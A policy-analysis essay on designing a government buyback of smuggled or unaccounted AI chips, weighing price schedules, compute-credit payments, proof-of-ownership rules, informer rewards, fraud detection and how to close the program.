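The rising schedule is the worst, because everyone waits and then receives more. Officials would rarely choose it, but they could end up with it by raising the price each time too few people came forward, as happened with the Stingers. The falling schedule brings in the chips soonest, but only if rents stay low enough. If rents rose to $3.28 an hour, the 3,000 chips would each earn more than $1,000 a month and their owners would wait. By the last month, $19,000 might be too little to persuade them to sell.

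A price that falls from the first day also penalizes holders of illegal chips for waiting, and many will want to see other people get paid and go home before they try it themselves. Officials could keep the price at $30,000 for three months and then lower it every month. Someone renting out an H100 would gain about $2,700 by waiting until the end of the three months, but that is a small drawback of giving nervous holders time to trust the program.

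Holders also have to believe that the government won't raise the price later. After a disappointing first year, the remaining chips would be just as dangerous, and officials would be tempted to offer more for them. A promise to pay earlier sellers the difference could help. If the government had bought 4,000 chips for $30,000 each and later raised the price by $10,000, it would owe those sellers $40 million before it bought another chip. That cost would discourage officials from raising the price, and people who sold early would lose nothing if it rose anyway.

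A budget cap limits spending and can encourage holders to sell sooner. A program with $150 million can buy 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each and then has to stop. But holders will hurry only if the money is likely enough to run out. If a rented-out H100 would be worth $12,600 after a year without the program, its owner would sell early only if the chance of the money running out by then was above 63%. A legislature can also add money, as Congress did for the Stingers, and holders who expect that will ignore the cap. Professional dealers can probably move faster than frightened holders, so the dealers may use up the budget first.

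### Paying in computing time

A government could pay in credit for computing time at a monitored data center. At $2.74 an hour, $30,000 of credit would buy about 10,900 hours on an H100, enough to run one continuously for 15 months. This would suit a start-up or university that had bought smuggled chips for ordinary work. It could continue that work with the credit but couldn't use it to buy another hidden chip.

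The government could supply the time from the surrendered chip after moving it to the monitored site. Running the chip for 15 months would cost about $7,500 under the earlier assumptions. The government would need less cash, though it would give up the $30,000 it could have earned by renting the chip to someone else.

Credit is worth little to a smuggler who doesn't run AI models, or to someone whose work inspectors would forbid. The program could let holders sell their credit, though buyers would probably want a discount. If credit sold for 70% of its face value, a dealer would get $21,000 for an H100. After paying $18,000 for the chip and $1,000 for transport, the dealer would make $2,000, compared with $11,000 under a cash program. The discount would also drive away some hidden holders, so a program might offer a choice between full credit and a smaller cash payment.

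Officials should set the credit in hours of computing time. If they set it in dollars and rents rose from $2.74 to $3.28 an hour, the credit would buy about 1,800 fewer hours. Someone who sold a chip early would then do worse than someone who kept one, and other chip holders would learn to wait.

### Whether a large mark-up is worth paying

Under the April 2026 proposal, the program might pay well above market value for unaccounted chips. A low offer would certainly fail to attract some holders, but if a program raises its offer, it usually has to pay the higher price to everyone, including those who would have accepted less.

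Suppose that holders would sell 5,000 hidden chips at $30,000 each, and that doubling the price would bring in another 1,500. Total spending would rise from $150 million to $390 million, or $160,000 for each extra chip. To bring that figure down to $75,000, the program would have to collect 15,000 chips in total, three times as many as at the lower price. Nobody knows how many more holders a higher price would attract. The Stinger program offered several times the missiles' original cost and still had trouble finding sellers, while Australia paid market value and collected hundreds of thousands of guns. Australia's ban probably explains more of that difference than the prices do.

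A higher price also makes bad claims more profitable. If rejected claims carry a $10,000 penalty, a dealer who pays $18,000 for a used H100 breaks even at a $30,000 payment when officials accept 70% of such claims. At $60,000, the dealer breaks even when they accept 40%, so officials would have to catch twice as many bad claims to deter the dealer.

A mark-up makes the most sense if governments have closed the factories and listed the chips they know about, because it is then hard to get another chip to redeem. But the remaining chips would also be scarcer, so rents and black-market prices might keep rising while the buyback price fell. Officials would have to offer the mark-up early, for a few months at most, and start seizing hidden chips soon after it ended. If they instead offered $30,000 for a year and then $60,000, they would pay the most to people who had hidden their chips the longest.

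## Deciding how much proof of ownership to demand, and when to stop paying

Holders of unaccounted chips often can't prove where the chips came from, and those who can may not want officials to see the evidence. A program that requires no proof of origin will attract these people, but it will also pay dealers who recently bought chips to redeem them.

Organizers of American gun buybacks usually ask no questions. Reuter and Mouzos explain that organizers offer anonymity because the people they most want to reach, those with illegal guns, are less likely to come without it. Police may check whether a gun is linked to a crime, but they don't use fingerprints on it to pursue the person who handed it in. Anonymity hasn't been enough to bring in the most dangerous guns. Research that Reuter and Mouzos cite found that people surrendered hardly any of the pistols that young offenders prefer, though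 low prices may be part of the reason.

### What each rule would let in

In the earlier example of a leaked buyback, there were 5,000 hidden H100s, and traders and companies bought or ordered another 6,500 after the leak. The table applies five rules to those chips. It assumes that nobody cheats, and it rests on four guesses:

- Half of the hidden holders without papers would accept $15,000.
- A fifth of all hidden holders would refuse to let staff read a serial number.
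- A list of missing chips would cover half of the hidden ones.
- An amnesty alone would bring in 200 chips.

| Rule | Hidden chips | Other chips | Total payments | Cost per hidden chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, no questions asked | 5,000 | 6,500 | $345 million | $69,000 |
| $30,000 with papers, $15,000 without | 3,000 | 0 | $60 million | $20,000 |
| $30,000, seller anonymous, serial number checked | 4,000 | 0 | $120 million | $30,000 |
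| $30,000, only for chips on a missing list | 2,000 | 0 | $60 million | $30,000 |
| Amnesty without payment | 200 | 0 | none | none |

### Paying less to people without papers

A lower price for chips without papers deters dealers because it is below the market price. A dealer who paid $18,000 for a used H100 would lose $3,000 by redeeming it for $15,000. The lower price doesn't deter a manufacturer who can make an H100 for $3,320, so staff would still have to check when each chip was made.

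The drawback is that the program pays least for the chips it is most meant to collect. In the example, 2,000 of the 4,000 hidden chips without papers stay hidden. The rule also makes a convincing invoice worth $15,000 per chip.

Like the refunds discussed earlier, the lower payment can encourage false claims if a dealer can fall back on it. Suppose a dealer pays $18,000 for a chip and presents a forged invoice, which officials accept with probability a. If they pay $15,000 whenever they reject the invoice, the dealer breaks even when

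30,000a + 15,000(1 − a) = 18,000,

which gives a = 20%. If officials instead keep the chip and pay nothing, the dealer needs a 60% chance of success. Sellers should therefore have to choose one of the two payments when they arrive, and anyone who presents a forged invoice should lose the chip.

### Keeping the seller anonymous but not the chip

Staff could check the chip against the factory's records and the register, as described earlier, without investigating the seller. In the example, this excludes every chip that traders and companies acquired after the leak, and hidden holders don't have to give their names.

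Some holders will still worry, because the factory's records show who first bought the chip. Investigators could trace it from that buyer to the smuggler, who might name his customers. The law could bar prosecutors from using the serial number against the person who surrendered the chip, but let them use it against whoever diverted it. American police treat surrendered guns in much the same way.

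Anonymity also weakens punishment, since officials can't fine someone they can't identify. Without the $10,000 penalty assumed earlier, the break-even acceptance rate for a dealer with an $18,000 chip falls from 70% to 60%, so officials have to catch 40% of bad claims instead of 30%. This is acceptable if the register is good, because checking serial numbers should then catch nearly all bad claims.

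Paying an anonymous seller is easier when the amounts are small. A program in Pittsburgh gave $50 gift certificates for handguns and $25 gift certificates for rifles and shotguns, and collected 7,184 guns over eight years. The eight chips in one server would earn the seller $240,000, and a bank will want to know who is receiving that much. A lawyer could collect the payment and keep the seller's name confidential.

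### Offering an amnesty without money

During its buyback, Australia also let people hand in unlicensed guns without punishment, but didn't pay for them. Chip holders have less reason to accept those terms. The holder in the earlier example, who risks losing a $20,000 chip and paying a $20,000 fine, is better off surrendering the chip for nothing only if the chance of a raid is above 50%. With an $80,000 fine, the threshold drops to 20%.

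An amnesty will therefore collect few chips unless enforcement is strict. But nobody will buy a chip to give it away, so officials can leave the amnesty open for years without attracting new supply.

### Paying only for chips on a missing list

A program could publish a list of missing serial numbers and pay only for those chips. Megaspeed's imports would be an obvious place to start, since Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them.

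Requiring a chip to be on the list of missing chips is stricter than checking it against the register. A dealer who buys an old H100 from a small company that never registered it can pass the register check, but that chip won't be on the list. Many hidden chips won't be on the list either, because nobody has noticed they are gone.

Better tracking would make the list more complete. The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement, and it allows periodic inspections, so a company might have time to move things before inspectors arrive. Shepardson and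 Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defense bill House leaders released on December 8, 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

Paying for chips on a missing list also gives people a reason to make more chips disappear. Reuter and Mouzos warn that gun buybacks can encourage theft, because selling to the police is quicker and safer than selling on the illegal market, even at a lower price. A data-center technician who stole an H100 could collect $30,000 without giving a name. Officials should stop adding chips to the payment list on the cut-off date. If someone hands in a chip that disappeared after that date, officials should return it to its owner and pay nothing. For chips stolen before that date, the government might have to compensate the original owner as well as pay the person who hands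 the chip in.

Officials could combine the list with two prices, paying $30,000 for a chip on the missing list, $15,000 for an old chip that is on neither the list nor the register, and nothing for a new or registered chip. The price would depend on the hardware, so a forged invoice would be useless. Under the table's assumptions, this would bring in 3,000 hidden chips for $75 million. Paying $30,000 for every old, unregistered chip would bring in another 1,000 hidden chips for an extra $45 million, or $45,000 each. That may be worth paying if the register is nearly complete. If many small owners never registered, the lower price is safer, because dealers will buy from those owners.

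### Paying for information

A government can also pay people to say where chips are. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would reward people who report violations of American export controls. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) sets these main terms:

- The government could pay an informer 10% to 30% of the fine it collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.
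- The information would have to be new to the government. People who aren't US citizens could qualify, but people on certain sanctions lists could not.
- Anyone could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but officials could require a name before paying.
- Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. They could ban someone who had sent several that weren't.
- Employers could not punish informers. One who lost a job for reporting could get it back, with double the lost pay.

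The House version is more generous in some ways. It would require the government to pay, but only for fines above $1 million, and would cover violations from before the law passed (Kean (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Covering past violations would matter for chips that smugglers have already moved.

Neither version seems close to becoming law. A House committee approved the companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and Representative Thomas Kean offered it as an amendment to the defense bill in June. After the Senate vote, wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* listed the Senate bill as "Held at the desk", meaning it was waiting for the House to act. The three chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe in the December defense bill don't include a reward program.

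If the government fined a company $20 million for diverting 1,000 H100s, the informer would receive $2 million to $6 million of it, or $2,000 to $6,000 per chip. Buying the same chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million. But the reward depends on collecting a fine, so an informer would get nothing for exposing an empty shell company or a buyer in China whom American courts can't reach. Someone who reported a start-up with 16 smuggled chips would probably get nothing under the House version, because the fine might well be under $1 million. A buyback is most useful for holdings of about that size.

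A government that wanted tips about small holdings could instead pay a fixed sum for each hidden chip it seized. This would also help the buyback by lowering the price holders will accept. The holder who sees a one-in-five chance of a raid values an illegal chip at $12,000. If neighbors and employees can earn money by reporting the chip, and the chance rises to two in five, it is worth only $4,000 to that holder.

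The draft treaty relies on whistleblowers too. Scher and colleagues list them among the ways to find existing chips, along with supply-chain records, electricity monitoring and short-notice inspections. They also want whistleblowers to help enforce the treaty's ban on dangerous AI research.

### Whether people could farm the rewards

A reward for information could also encourage the smuggling it is meant to reduce. No chip reward program has run yet, so the terms of the proposals are the only guide to how people might abuse one.

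A smuggler would find it hard to exploit a reporting reward that is paid as a share of the fine. If a company arranged for an employee to report it and split the reward, the company would pay the whole fine and the two would get back at most 30% of it.

A bigger problem is that employees may earn more by waiting to report. Suppose an employee sees a company divert 100 chips, which would lead to a $2 million fine. Reporting it at once would earn the employee at most $600,000. If the company later diverts 1,000 chips and the fine rises to $20 million, even the minimum reward is $2 million. On average, the employee earns more by waiting if the chance that nobody else reports the company first is above 30%. Officials can reduce the incentive to wait by paying more for early reports, but the Senate's range of 10% to 30% of the fine is too narrow to offset a tenfold increase in smuggling.

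A fixed reward per chip gives people a reason to plant chips and report them. At $3,000 per H100-equivalent, an informer who planted a used H100 would lose money, because they would give up an $18,000 chip. But an old V100 sells for about $60 and has roughly an eighth of an H100's computing power, so reporting one would earn about $380. The same V100 would bring nearly $1,900 in a buyback that paid $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Both the reward program and the buyback should exclude such old models or pay only scrap value for them.

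A broker might also sell smuggled chips and then report the buyer. The Senate bill would disqualify anyone who got their information by breaking criminal law. That would probably exclude this broker, but it might also exclude people who took a small part in a smuggling operation and know the most about it.

Informers lose little by making false reports, which take up investigators' time. The Senate bill would pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. The ban on people who repeatedly send bad reports would be hard to enforce against anonymous informers.

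### Four signs of abuse

If officials expected 5,000 hidden chips and have already received 7,000 claims, dealers may have found a way past the checks. But the estimate could also be wrong, since nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Officials should pause new appointments for a week or two and trace a random sample of the chips they have bought. If they trace 200 and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad claims is probably below 1.5%, and they can raise the estimate and resume appointments. Liberia's disarmament program stretched its budget instead when it enrolled far more people than planned.

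**Large lots.** Someone who brings in 400 boards could be a dealer, a bankrupt start-up or a middleman for frightened holders. The program could accept up to 16 boards without an appointment, to match the draft treaty's limit, and check the serial numbers of larger lots before agreeing to a date. A dealer could get around this by sending 25 people with 16 boards each, and staff wouldn't recognize them if sellers were anonymous. So staff should also look for chips from the same original sale being brought in by different sellers.

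If many claims are for chips made just before the cut-off date, a manufacturer may have rushed them out or someone may have altered the factory's records. The chips could also come from one big smuggled order. Officials should compare the claims with the factory's output. If 10% of eligible H100s were made in January but 40% of the claims are for January chips, officials should hold the January claims and ask the manufacturer who first bought the chips. They can keep paying everyone else.

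If used H100s go from $18,000 to $24,000 after the program opens, dealers may be buying them to redeem. Chip prices can also jump without a buyback, so officials can compare chips that qualify with similar ones that don't, such as H100s made after the cut-off date. If the qualifying chips rise by 30% and the others by 5%, the program is probably responsible for most of the difference. A rising price may also mean that the buyback is taking chips away from other buyers, as intended. Officials should trace a sample of chips before deciding whether to stop paying, and limit how many they buy each week in the meantime.

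If officials find abuse through any of these checks, they need to change the rules quickly, as New York did after paying for 3D-printed gun parts. They should still pay for chips they already accepted under the old rules, unless the seller lied. Otherwise, honest holders will worry that they won't be paid either.

### When to close the program

American gun buybacks usually last weeks or months, partly because of administrative costs, according to Reuter and Mouzos. A chip buyback could run for longer, but officials should track how much it spends per hidden chip in the latest month. Suppose the program pays $30,000 for every chip. If 90% of the chips it buys in the first month were hidden, each hidden chip costs about $33,000. If only a quarter of the chips it buys in the tenth month were hidden, each hidden chip costs $120,000. Once investigators can find hidden chips for less than the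 latest month's cost by paying for information, they should get the money instead.

Ending the buyback also carries a risk. In the Delhi story, the breeders released their cobras when the payments stopped. Suppose dealers have bought 2,000 used H100s from registered data centers for $18,000 each, hoping to get them past the checks, and 1,000 hidden holders still haven't decided whether to sell. If the buyback ends then, the dealers will sell to the highest bidder, as the traders would have done after the leak.

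Closing the buyback without notice costs nothing and stops dealers from buying any more chips for redemption. But it leaves all 3,000 of these chips unmonitored, and it penalizes hidden holders who were about to come forward. They would have less reason to trust another program.

A final month at $30,000 would cost $90 million if all 3,000 chips were turned in. It would also give dealers a month to buy more at $18,000 and make $12,000 on each.

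It would be better to offer $18,000 in the final month and accept the dealers' chips too. Buying all 3,000 would cost $54 million, and nobody would profit by buying more chips to redeem. The government could resell the dealers' 2,000 chips to registered data centers and recover much of the $36 million it paid for them. Officials shouldn't promise this in advance, because dealers who knew they could get their money back would buy more freely.

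Some hidden holders would refuse $18,000 for a chip worth $20,000 to them. A ban on possessing unregistered chips, starting the day after the last payment, could persuade them to sell. At the raid risk and fine assumed earlier, keeping the chip would be worth only $12,000. Officials would need to announce the ban with the final offer and be ready to enforce it. For smuggled chips that are already illegal, the ban would add little incentive to sell unless the chance of a raid also rose.

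After the ban begins, holders should still be able to surrender chips without punishment, but they should not be paid for them. Otherwise, a holder who missed the deadline could avoid punishment only by hiding the chip better or selling it to someone who would hide it.
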